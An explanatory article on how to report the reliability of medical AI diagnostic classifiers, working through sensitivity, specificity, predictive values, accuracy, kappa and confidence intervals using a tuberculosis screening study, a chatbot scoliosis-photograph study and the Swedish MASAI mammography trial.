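# How to Report the Reliability of a Medical AI Diagnostic Classifier

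## The two-by-two table and the measures taken from it

A diagnostic classifier is software that uses a patient's data, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal photograph or a heart tracing, to classify a disease as present or absent. Some classifiers can also give no answer. Most current ones are built by machine learning, in which developers fit the software to many examples with known diagnoses instead of writing the rule by hand. A doctor deciding whether to rely on one therefore has to look at how often it was right on patients whose true condition was established by other means, and whether its errors were missed disease or false alarms. This record starts as four counts. Most of the percentages in a published evaluation are fractions made from these counts, and the choice of fraction can make the same software look excellent or nearly useless.

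### From a score to a call

Most classifiers first compute a number. qXR, a commercial program that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, gives each image a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means a more suspicious image, but the score is not a probability of disease. To turn scores into results, someone has to choose a decision threshold. Scores at or above it count as positive, and lower scores count as negative. The manufacturer of qXR recommends a threshold of 0.5.

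Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on the screening of 52,835 people in Ugandan communities with qXR. It estimates that at a threshold of 0.5 the software identified 79.1% of the people with tuberculosis and correctly cleared 94.8% of those without it. At 0.1, the estimates were 89.9% and 83.6%. The lower threshold about halves the missed cases and triples the false alarms, each of which uses up a laboratory test. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing the threshold is a medical decision, not a statistical one, because it depends on how each kind of error affects the patient.

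Researchers need a reference standard to determine who has the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the "best available method" for establishing whether the condition is present. It may be a single test, several tests combined by a fixed rule, or a period of follow-up. If the comparison method is not a reference standard, FDA advises against using the terms sensitivity and specificity and recommends "percent agreement" instead, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

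Even the best available method may not reach every patient. In Uganda it was a laboratory test of sputum, and for most of the study the researchers asked for sputum only from people whom qXR scored 0.1 or higher. About 83% of those screened, nearly 44,000 people, scored lower. Sung and colleagues assumed that one in 1,000 of them would have tested positive, which adds about 44 cases to the 382 that the sputum tests found. If the true figure were three in 1,000, there would be about 130 additional cases, and the estimated share of cases that qXR finds at a threshold of 0.5 would drop from 79.1% to 65.6%.

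### Four counts and five measures

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and correctly classifies 90% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it. The table's columns show the reference standard's results and its rows show the classifier's.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive | 90 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 180 |
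| Classifier negative | 10 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The share of tested patients who have the disease, here 10%, is the prevalence. The usual measures follow from the counts:

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill patients whom the classifier calls positive | TP/(TP+FN) | 90/100 = 90% |
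| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom it calls negative | TN/(TN+FP) | 810/900 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive calls that are right | TP/(TP+FP) | 90/180 = 50% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of negative calls that are right | TN/(TN+FN) | 810/820 = 98.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all calls that are right | (TP+TN)/all | 900/1,000 = 90% |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, starting from the patient's true condition, which nobody knows on the day of the test. The predictive values are calculated along the rows, starting from the classifier's result, so they are closer to what a clinician needs, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. A doctor should expect a positive result from this classifier to be wrong half the time, although the software correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones.

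Accuracy combines the two kinds of error. A program that called all 1,000 patients healthy would be right 900 times, which is also 90%, but would miss every sick patient. Accuracy is nonetheless widely used. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed the 126 classification papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. They found that 72% used accuracy, more than any other measure. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts, is one possible replacement.

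### What prevalence changes

The same classifier might be used to test 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic where half have the disease, and 1,000 people in a screening programme where 1% do.

| Prevalence | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 98.8% |
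| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 90% | 90% | 8.3% | 99.9% |

Sensitivity and specificity stay put because each uses only one column, and a change in the size of a column does not alter the proportions inside it. PPV takes one cell from each column, so it moves with their relative size:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At 1% prevalence, PPV is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, so eleven in twelve positive calls are false alarms. Bringing PPV back to 50% at the same prevalence and sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.1%.

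PPV varies just as much in real clinics. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a newer version of qXR, again at a threshold of 0.5, on 238 patients with advanced HIV disease in Maputo, Mozambique. Of these patients, 116 (49%) had a recorded diagnosis of tuberculosis. The software called 68 patients positive, and 58 of them had a recorded diagnosis, a PPV of 85%. In the Ugandan screening programme, fewer than one participant in 100 had a positive sputum test. Of the 2,630 people there with a score of 0.5 or more and a valid sputum result, 327 tested positive, a PPV of 12%. Prevalence explains only part of this gap, because the reference standard in Maputo was the clinicians' recorded diagnosis, and the laboratory had confirmed only 13 of the 58 cases.

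Sensitivity can also differ between groups of patients. In Maputo, the software found 58 of the 116 patients with tuberculosis, or 50%, compared with an estimated 79% in Uganda. Specificity was 92% (112 of 122). Tuberculosis in people with severely weakened immunity often looks faint or unusual on an X-ray, and sometimes does not show at all, so the same threshold catches fewer of them. Of the 170 patients the software classified as negative, 58 had the disease.

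*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable". This is the usual teaching and is true of the arithmetic, but it is not a safe assumption about patients. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) write in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, which explains a widely used reporting checklist, that diagnostic accuracy is "not a fixed property of a test". The direction of the change is also hard to predict. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) compared 13 conventional tests in patients with and without a doctor's referral to a specialist. For all seven signs and symptoms, sensitivity was 3 to 30 percentage points lower in referred patients, though most of the differences were within the range of chance.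 One would expect it to be higher, because symptoms are further along by the time of referral. For ultrasound in sinusitis, sensitivity was 22 points higher in referred patients.

FDA's guidance warns that a study's results will look better than the device's performance in actual use if the study enrols only very healthy people and people with severe disease, leaving out the difficult cases. This is called spectrum bias.

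### One curve for every threshold

Researchers often summarise a classifier by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every threshold, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it doesn't show how the classifier performs at any particular one. In Uganda, qXR had an AUC of 0.92 whether clinics set the threshold at 0.5 or at 0.1. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no patient would be classified as positive at the old threshold.

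### Confidence intervals

Each of these percentages comes from a limited number of patients, and another group from the same clinics would have produced somewhat different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would include the true value 95% of the time. Its width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients, as André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*.

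Each measure needs its own interval because each has its own denominator. In the 1,000-patient example, the sensitivity of 90% is based on 100 ill patients and has an interval of about 83% to 94%. The specificity, also 90%, is based on 900 healthy patients and has an interval of 88% to 92%. The PPV of 50% is based on 180 positive results and has an interval of 43% to 57%. At 1% prevalence, the same sensitivity would mean that the classifier detected 9 of 10 ill patients, and the interval would run from 60% to 98%. Even with 1,000 patients, that study could not show whether the classifier misses one case in 50 or two in five.

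For this reason FDA recommends giving fractions as well as percentages. In its worked example, a test is positive for 44 of 51 people with a condition, a sensitivity of 86.3% (interval 74.3% to 93.2%), and negative for 168 of 169 people without it, a specificity of 99.4% (interval 96.7% to 99.9%). FDA calculated these intervals with the score method. The simplest textbook formula, the Wald interval, would put the upper limit for specificity at 100.6%, which is impossible. André and colleagues tested several methods on 24 imaging tasks and found that a trustworthy interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task. A report should therefore state both the interval and the method used to calculate it.

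Intervals matter most when someone claims that one classifier beats another. In the papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined, the median test set held 500 images, and the typical lead over the next best method was one percentage point of accuracy. With 500 images, an accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that confirming a one-point lead would take at least eight times as many images, and that the chance of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the papers.

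A confidence interval measures only sampling uncertainty. The interval for the Ugandan sensitivity of 79.1% runs from 74.3% to 83.2%, but a different assumption about untested people gives a sensitivity of 65.6%, well below that range. If the assumption behind the 79.1% was wrong, including more patients would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to the truth.

### What the four counts cannot settle

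Fractions of TP, FP, FN and TN don't measure how bad each kind of error is. In tuberculosis screening, a false positive leads to a sputum test, while a false negative may leave an infectious person untreated. According to Cohen and colleagues, a test that doctors use to rule a disease out needs very high sensitivity, and one that they use to rule it in needs very high specificity. Weighing the two harms numerically requires a further measure, such as net benefit, which subtracts weighted false positives from the cases found. The table also has no cell for patients without a valid reading from the software. At the Maputo health centre that shared its X-ray machine with the HIV clinic, this was true of 270 of 2,695 patients. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on whether researchers leave such inconclusive outputs out, count them as errors or treat them as positive calls.

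## How accuracy misled in a study of scoliosis photographs

In the example of 1,000 patients, a program that called everyone healthy was as accurate as a useful classifier. If most of the patients are ill, a program that calls almost everyone ill is just as accurate. Aydin, Duygu and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Clinical Failure of General-Purpose AI in Photographic Scoliosis Assessment*, which tested whether general-purpose chatbots can recognise scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, in photographs. They wanted to know whether families could get a reliable first opinion from a chatbot before seeing a doctor.

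### The study

The researchers enrolled 97 consecutive patients aged 10 to 18 who came to Ege University in Izmir, Turkey, for a first scoliosis assessment between January and June 2025. They photographed each patient from nine views, standing, bending and sitting. Four raters judged the pictures: ChatGPT (GPT-4o, released in May 2024), Claude (3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025) and two orthopaedic residents, who did not know the patients' histories or X-ray results. The researchers prompted each chatbot to act as a spinal deformity specialist and choose between adolescent idiopathic scoliosis, the common form with no known cause, and postural asymmetry, an uneven stance without a structural curve.

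The reference standard combined X-rays, a physical examination and preset treatment criteria. A senior spinal surgeon measured the Cobb angle, the angle of the spine's sideways curve, three times on each X-ray, and the team used the mean. Scoliosis requires a curve of at least 10 degrees and rotation of the vertebrae. By this standard, 74 of the 97 patients had scoliosis and 23 had postural asymmetry.

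The report's abstract and conclusions identify the second chatbot as Claude 2, an older model, but the methods section lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its release date, which is probably correct. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, nevertheless attributes the results to Claude 2. The researchers also allowed three attempts per patient with reworded prompts, but they do not explain which answer counted when the attempts disagreed.

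### Rebuilding the counts

Aydin and colleagues published percentages without the four counts, but the counts can be calculated from the percentages and the sizes of the two groups. ChatGPT's sensitivity was 97.3%, so it found 72 of the 74 patients with scoliosis and missed two. Its specificity was 0%, so it wrongly flagged all 23 people without scoliosis. These counts give a PPV of 72/95 (75.8%) and an NPV of 0/2 (0%), which match the published values. The same method reproduces every published predictive value for the other three raters.

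| Rater | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 97.3% (90.6–99.7) | 0% (0–14.8) | 74.2% |
| Claude | 61 | 13 | 18 | 5 | 82.4% (71.8–90.3) | 21.7% (7.5–43.7) | 68.0% |
| First resident | 67 | 7 | 17 | 6 | 90.5% (81.5–96.1) | 26.1% (10.2–48.4) | 75.3% |
| Second resident | 67 | 7 | 18 | 5 | 90.5% (81.5–96.1) | 21.7% (7.5–43.7) | 74.2% |
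| "Scoliosis" for everyone | 74 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 76.3% |

The bottom row shows a rule that ignores the photographs and gives every patient the same answer. It is right about 74 of the 97 patients, and none of the four raters did as well. Anyone can calculate this baseline by dividing the size of the larger group by the total number of patients. If a classifier's accuracy is no higher than this baseline, it is no evidence that the classifier can recognise the disease.

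ChatGPT and the second resident were each right 72 times. The resident missed seven patients with scoliosis and correctly cleared five without it, while ChatGPT missed two and correctly cleared nobody. Accuracy alone would have ranked ChatGPT level with an orthopaedic resident and six points ahead of Claude, the only chatbot that correctly cleared anyone. Aydin and colleagues also reported sensitivity and specificity, and they included ChatGPT's 0% specificity in their abstract.

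### Why accuracy follows the larger group

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the share of patients in each group, as Grunau and Linn (2018) show in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*:

Accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

ChatGPT's accuracy was 0.973 × 0.763 + 0 × 0.237 = 0.742. About three-quarters of the patients had scoliosis, so sensitivity had about three times the weight of specificity, and even a specificity of zero could lower accuracy by only 24 percentage points.

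The weights come from the mix of patients in the study. ChatGPT's accuracy would have been 49% with the same sensitivity and specificity but equal numbers of people with and without scoliosis. It would be about 2% among adolescents in general, 1% to 3% of whom have scoliosis according to Aydin and colleagues.

Grunau and Linn's own example is an exercise stress test for coronary disease, which was positive in 60% of patients with the disease and negative in 91% of those without it. In the study that produced these figures, 65% of the patients had the disease and the test's accuracy was 71%. Grunau and Linn calculate that the same test would have an accuracy of 89% if 5% of patients had the disease, and 63% if 90% did. The accuracy researchers report therefore depends partly on how many ill and healthy people they choose to enrol.

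### Measures that correct for the mix

Specificity alone shows that ChatGPT failed, and so do some single-number summaries, such as balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is what accuracy would be if the two groups were the same size. Any rule that ignores the patient has an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, whether it calls everyone ill, calls everyone healthy or tosses a coin. ChatGPT's balanced accuracy is 48.6%.

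Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between two sets of labels, here a rater's calls and the reference standard, with the agreement that chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For kappa, observed agreement is accuracy, which was 74.2% for ChatGPT. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from a rater who makes the same number of positive calls at random. ChatGPT called 95 of the 97 patients positive (97.9%), and 76.3% of the patients had scoliosis, so random calls would on average be correctly positive for 74.7% of patients and correctly negative for 0.5%, or 75.2% in total. Kappa is then (0.742 − 0.752)/(1 − 0.752), or −0.039. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The MCC, the correlation between the calls and the true disease status, behaves similarly here.

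| Rater | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.2% | 48.6% | −0.039 | −0.08 |
| Claude | 68.0% | 52.1% | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| First resident | 75.3% | 58.3% | 0.196 | 0.21 |
| Second resident | 74.2% | 56.1% | 0.147 | 0.16 |
| "Scoliosis" for everyone | 76.3% | 50% | 0 | undefined |

The rule with the highest accuracy now scores below both residents and Claude. None of the four raters does well, and the chatbots score close to blind guessing.

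Aydin and colleagues overinterpret the negative kappa when they describe ChatGPT as performing "worse than random chance" and its answers as inversely related to the true diagnoses. The interval for kappa runs from −0.214 to 0.136, which includes zero, and kappa is negative because the only two people ChatGPT called negative both had scoliosis. Two people drawn at random from the 97 would both have scoliosis 58% of the time (74/97 × 73/96). The counts fit a chatbot that answers "scoliosis" almost regardless of the photographs, and they give no evidence that its answers were reversed.

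### What 23 patients can establish

ChatGPT was wrong about all 23 patients without scoliosis, yet the 95% interval for its specificity reaches 14.8%, because a classifier that is occasionally right can still be wrong about 23 patients in a row. If its true specificity were 5%, this would happen 31% of the time (0.95 to the power of 23). At 10% it would happen 9% of the time, and at 14.8%, 2.5% of the time. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method puts the upper limit there because 2.5% is the usual cut-off for each end of a 95% interval. The simple Wald formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which is too narrow for 23 patients.

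The upper limit hardly matters for ChatGPT, because a test that cleared 15% of healthy patients would also be of little use. The small group does limit comparisons between raters, however. Claude correctly cleared five of these patients and ChatGPT cleared none. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same rater one time in 16. This suggests that Claude's specificity was better, but does not establish it at the usual 5% threshold.

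Aydin and colleagues required a specificity above 90% for clinical use, but the study was also too small to show that any rater met this condition. Even a rater who correctly classified all 23 patients without scoliosis would have had a 95% confidence interval from 85.2% to 100%. They had planned the sample around a target sensitivity of 85%, which called for 70 patients with scoliosis and left the other group small. Estimating a specificity of about 90% to within five points either way takes roughly 140 patients without the disease.

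A larger sample from the same clinic would still not answer the families' question. All 23 patients without scoliosis had an uneven posture and a recent X-ray, so they were harder to tell apart from the scoliosis group than most adolescents would be. ChatGPT might correctly clear a larger share of children without scoliosis in the general population. But the study's photographs came from a digital SLR camera under controlled lighting, with the patient in a calibration frame, so ChatGPT might do worse with phone pictures taken at home. Aydin and colleagues nonetheless extrapolate from their result to more than 750,000 false alarms among adolescents worldwide.

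### Comparison with people and purpose-built software

The residents also gave far too many false alarms, 17 and 18 out of 23. Aydin and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, because a still picture hardly shows the rotation of the spine that separates scoliosis from poor posture. The choice of patients probably matters as well. In *Educating Parents Improves Their Ability to Recognize Adolescent Idiopathic Scoliosis*, parents without any instruction recognised 68.8% of the children with scoliosis and cleared 74.0% of those without it. Parents are unlikely to be three times as good as orthopaedic residents at clearing healthy children. The gap more likely comes from differences in the children, the material and how readily each group raised the alarm, but the two studies cannot separate these explanations.

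Purpose-built software had done better on photographs years earlier, though its accuracy did not show it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of deep learning algorithms for scoliosis screening*, tested an algorithm on 400 photographs of backs. It had a sensitivity of 80.7%, a specificity of 58.0% and an accuracy of 75.0%, compared with an accuracy of 72.4% for human specialists. These percentages imply 300 people with scoliosis and 100 without, so calling all 400 scoliotic would also have scored 75.0%. The algorithm's accuracy is also less than a point above ChatGPT's in Izmir. However, its balanced accuracy is 69% and its kappa is 0.37, well above any of the four raters there. A low accuracy relative to the one-answer rule is therefore a reason to look at other measures, not proof that a classifier is useless.

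### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both chatbots, but no published study appears to have given newer models the same task. *From Algorithms to Clinics* (Kosińska, Fabijan and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI for scoliosis, based on a literature search up to 31 July 2026. It describes purpose-built programs that analyse back photographs, including one with an AUC of 0.93, and several tests of chatbots on X-rays or written questions, but no test of a chatbot on photographs.

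Accuracy on X-rays also needs to be compared with the one-answer rule. AuntMinnie's *LLMs excel at scoliosis detection on spine x-rays* describes a test of five chatbots on 171 spine X-rays, in which accuracy reached 94%. How impressive that is depends on how many of the X-rays showed scoliosis. If 160 did, answering "scoliosis" every time would also score 94%.

Evidence from other kinds of image is mixed. Rajpurkar (2026) tested models on 955 multiple-choice questions about everyday medical photographs, and the best, Gemini 3, answered 78% correctly. That figure doesn't separate missed disease from false alarms. *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* of bone lesions on X-rays reports both sensitivity and specificity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 99.1% of the lesions but correctly identified only 3.8% of the normal images, much like ChatGPT in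 Izmir. ChatGPT 5.2 missed more lesions but raised fewer false alarms, with a sensitivity of 68.9% and a specificity of 91.6%. Aydin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the architecture of such models, but ChatGPT 5.2's result suggests that so many false alarms are not inevitable, although it comes from a different task.

The published figures imply that about half of the bone X-rays showed a lesion, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on them comes to about 51%. ChatGPT made the same kind of error on the scoliosis photographs, but its accuracy was 74% because three-quarters of the patients had scoliosis.

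## Measuring missed cancers in a breast screening trial

About three-quarters of the patients in the scoliosis study had the disease, but fewer than one in 100 women who come for breast screening has cancer, and a false negative can go unnoticed for years. Researchers in southwest Sweden faced both problems in the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI).

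### How the score routed each mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader without missing more cancers. The software, Transpara 1.7.0 from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The company calibrates the scores so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each level.

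One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks around suspicious spots after a first look without them. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and the readers had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

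*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 106,106 women aged 40 to 80 came for routine screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and only 172 declined to join. Once a woman's images were in the hospital's archive, a random number generator assigned her to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. The radiologists knew the assignment, but the women and the staff who took the images did not. Before a session, each radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

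The software failed to process 342 examinations in the AI group. Those women received standard reading, and the researchers still counted them in the AI group. This is the right way to judge the procedure, because a clinic that bought the software would have the same kind of failures.

### Three reports, one trial

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a safety check on the first 80,000 women in the trial. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with double reading. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 per 1,000. Hernström and colleagues then reported the cancers and recalls for all participants. The most recent report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström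 and colleagues, 2026), adds the cancers that screening missed. These are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines the reports, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The two counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

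| Measure | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,110, or 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1,027, or 1.9% (1.8–2.1) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338, or 6.4 per 1,000 (5.7–7.1) | 262, or 5.0 per 1,000 (4.4–5.6) |
| False positives | 772, or 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 765, or 1.4% (1.3–1.6) |
| Interval cancers | 82, or 1.55 per 1,000 (1.23–1.92) | 93, or 1.76 per 1,000 (1.42–2.15) |
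| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers (interval 9% to 51%), had seven more false positives, and did 44% fewer readings.

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI-supported reading than with double reading, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported procedure narrowly met this criterion. The trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes no difference. Lång and colleagues had calculated the sample size to rule out the 20% increase, and would have needed more than half a million women in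 each group to have the usual 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

News coverage misreported some of these figures. A table in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* gives 75 and 89 invasive interval cancers "per 1,000 women", but those are total counts. The rates are about 1.4 and 1.7 per 1,000. The headline is also wrong, because the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

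### Accuracy when almost everyone is healthy

Screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. If those were the only cancers, a program that called every woman healthy would be 99.4% accurate. The MASAI counts give a similar result when interval cancers are treated as the false negatives.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported reading | 338 | 82 | 772 | 51,851 | 98.4% |
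| Double reading | 262 | 93 | 765 | 51,752 | 98.4% |
| "Healthy" for everyone in the AI group | 0 | 420 | 0 | 52,623 | 99.2% |

The two groups differ by 76 cancers found and by about a hundredth of a percentage point in accuracy. A rule that labels every woman cancer-free would be more accurate than either group's screening.

Specificity needs care for the same reason. Among 1,000 screened women, one percentage point of specificity is about ten women, which is more than the number who have cancer. In MASAI's AI group, one point would be 526 women, compared with 338 cancers found. Rounding specificity to the nearest whole number can therefore hide more false alarms than there are cancers, so a report on screening should give decimals or, better, false alarms per 1,000 women.

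The same arithmetic applies to non-inferiority margins. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography software, working alone, with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The software's specificity was 94.3% and the reader's was 95.2%, which counted as non-inferior because the study allowed a margin of five percentage points. Per 1,000 women, the software raised about nine more false alarms and found 1.8 more cancers. The margin would have allowed about 50 more false alarms per 1,000. Accuracy would count each of those false alarms as heavily as a missed cancer.

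### Why sensitivity had to wait

Doctors examine the women whom the radiologists recall and take a biopsy if they still suspect cancer. They do not biopsy women with negative results. At first, the researchers therefore know how many positive results are right but cannot tell how many negative ones are wrong. If the MASAI team had calculated sensitivity from biopsies alone, they would have got 100% in both groups (338 out of 338 and 262 out of 262).

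This error, called verification bias, arises when the result of the test under study determines who gets the reference standard. It inflates sensitivity because patients whom the test missed drop out of the denominator. Specificity hardly changes when disease is rare. Counting the 82 women with missed cancers as healthy would change it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The tuberculosis researchers in Uganda had the same problem and made an assumption about the people they had not tested. The Swedish researchers could wait for the cancer registry instead, and their first sensitivity figures appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial.

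Verification bias also makes software look more accurate than it is when researchers test it on old images. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested software on the mammograms of 1,254 women with breast cancer. The software gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 40.0% of the interval cancers, or 79.9% of all the cancers. A study that left out the interval cancers would have reported 92.7%, which partly measures how well the software agrees with radiologists, because they had already found every cancer in that group.

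The choice of which cancers to count can decide whether an upgrade looks like an improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial program, apparently Transpara. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which readers had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so there was no gain.

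### What two years of follow-up leaves out

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, because some interval cancers were absent or not visible at screening. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies that found highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram in about 20% to 30% of interval cancers. Counting cancers that nobody could have seen as errors understates the readers' sensitivity.

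Other cancers bias the figure upward instead. A slow-growing tumour that the readers missed may cause no symptoms for two years, in which case it is never counted. This seems to have happened often in MASAI. Randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 45. More likely, the double-reading group had about 65 more cancers that nobody had found when follow-up ended. If so, the sensitivity of double reading was about 63%, not 73.8%. The figure for AI-supported reading is also too high by an unknown amount, since that group must have had undiscovered cancers too.

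In situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the place where they began, show the problem most clearly. The radiologists found 68 of them with AI support and 45 with double reading, yet Allegretto gives a slightly lower sensitivity for in situ cancer with AI (90.7%) than without (91.8%). This is because in situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so few of those missed turn up as interval cancers (seven with AI and four without).

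A rise in sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers. Suppose the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other group. Its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%, which would have produced more than two-thirds of the reported gain. The interval cancer rate does not have this weakness, because its denominator is every woman in the group.

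A screening sensitivity means little without the length of follow-up. A British study of Google's software followed women for 39 months and found a sensitivity of 43.7% for the first reader and 54.1% for the software. Its figures imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, more than twice the Swedish count. Part of the difference is that British women start screening later, at around 50. But longer follow-up also includes cancers found at the next screening round, which count as misses for the earlier reading.

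Researchers can also look for missed cancers directly by giving women with negative mammograms a more sensitive test. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers offered MRI scans to some women whose mammograms were negative but whose risk AI software rated as high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the women who had the scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This is evidence that the group had many cancers that MRI could detect. The result does not give the sensitivity of mammography, because women with a low AI risk had no scan.

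### The software and the readers together

The 80.5% sensitivity is for the whole reading procedure, not Transpara alone. One or two radiologists read each image, knowing its score, with marks on the suspicious cases and an instruction about the top 1%. Changing any of these could change the sensitivity.

Lång and colleagues published the numbers of recalls and cancers at each score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, which allows a rough comparison with the software on its own.

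| Who decides | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without a known cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with the software | 861 | 244 | 617 |
| Software alone, recalling every score of 10 | 2,875 | at least 208 | up to 2,667 |
| Software alone, recalling only extra high risk | 490 | at least 136 | up to 354 |

Used alone at the lower threshold, the software would have recalled more than three times as many women as the radiologists did and found fewer cancers. At the higher threshold, it would have missed nearly half of the cancers that the radiologists found. The comparison is slightly unfair to the software because the radiologists did not recall most of the women with a score of 10, and any cancers among the women not recalled are missing from the table. This is verification bias again, since the radiologists decided who had further tests. Hernström and colleagues report that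 radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software rated as extra high risk, and they credit the low false-positive rate to the radiologists' willingness to overrule the software.

Readers can also overrule software that is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, researchers replaced the second of two readers with AI for 50,000 British women and had 22 readers settle the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The arbitrators rejected many of the software's false alarms, but also some correct flags in women later found to have interval cancers or cancers at the next screening round. A test of the software alone would have counted those cancers as detected.

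Results for software alone also do not carry over to radiologists who use it. In its practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging notes that AI clearly beat radiologists in reader studies, which use images selected for research. On scans from consecutive screening patients, AI performed about as well as the radiologists who originally read them. How clinics combine AI with radiologists also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised cancer detection by 4% to 5%, far below the 29% increase in MASAI. They suggest the difference could come from the software or from how much of its output the radiologists saw while reading.

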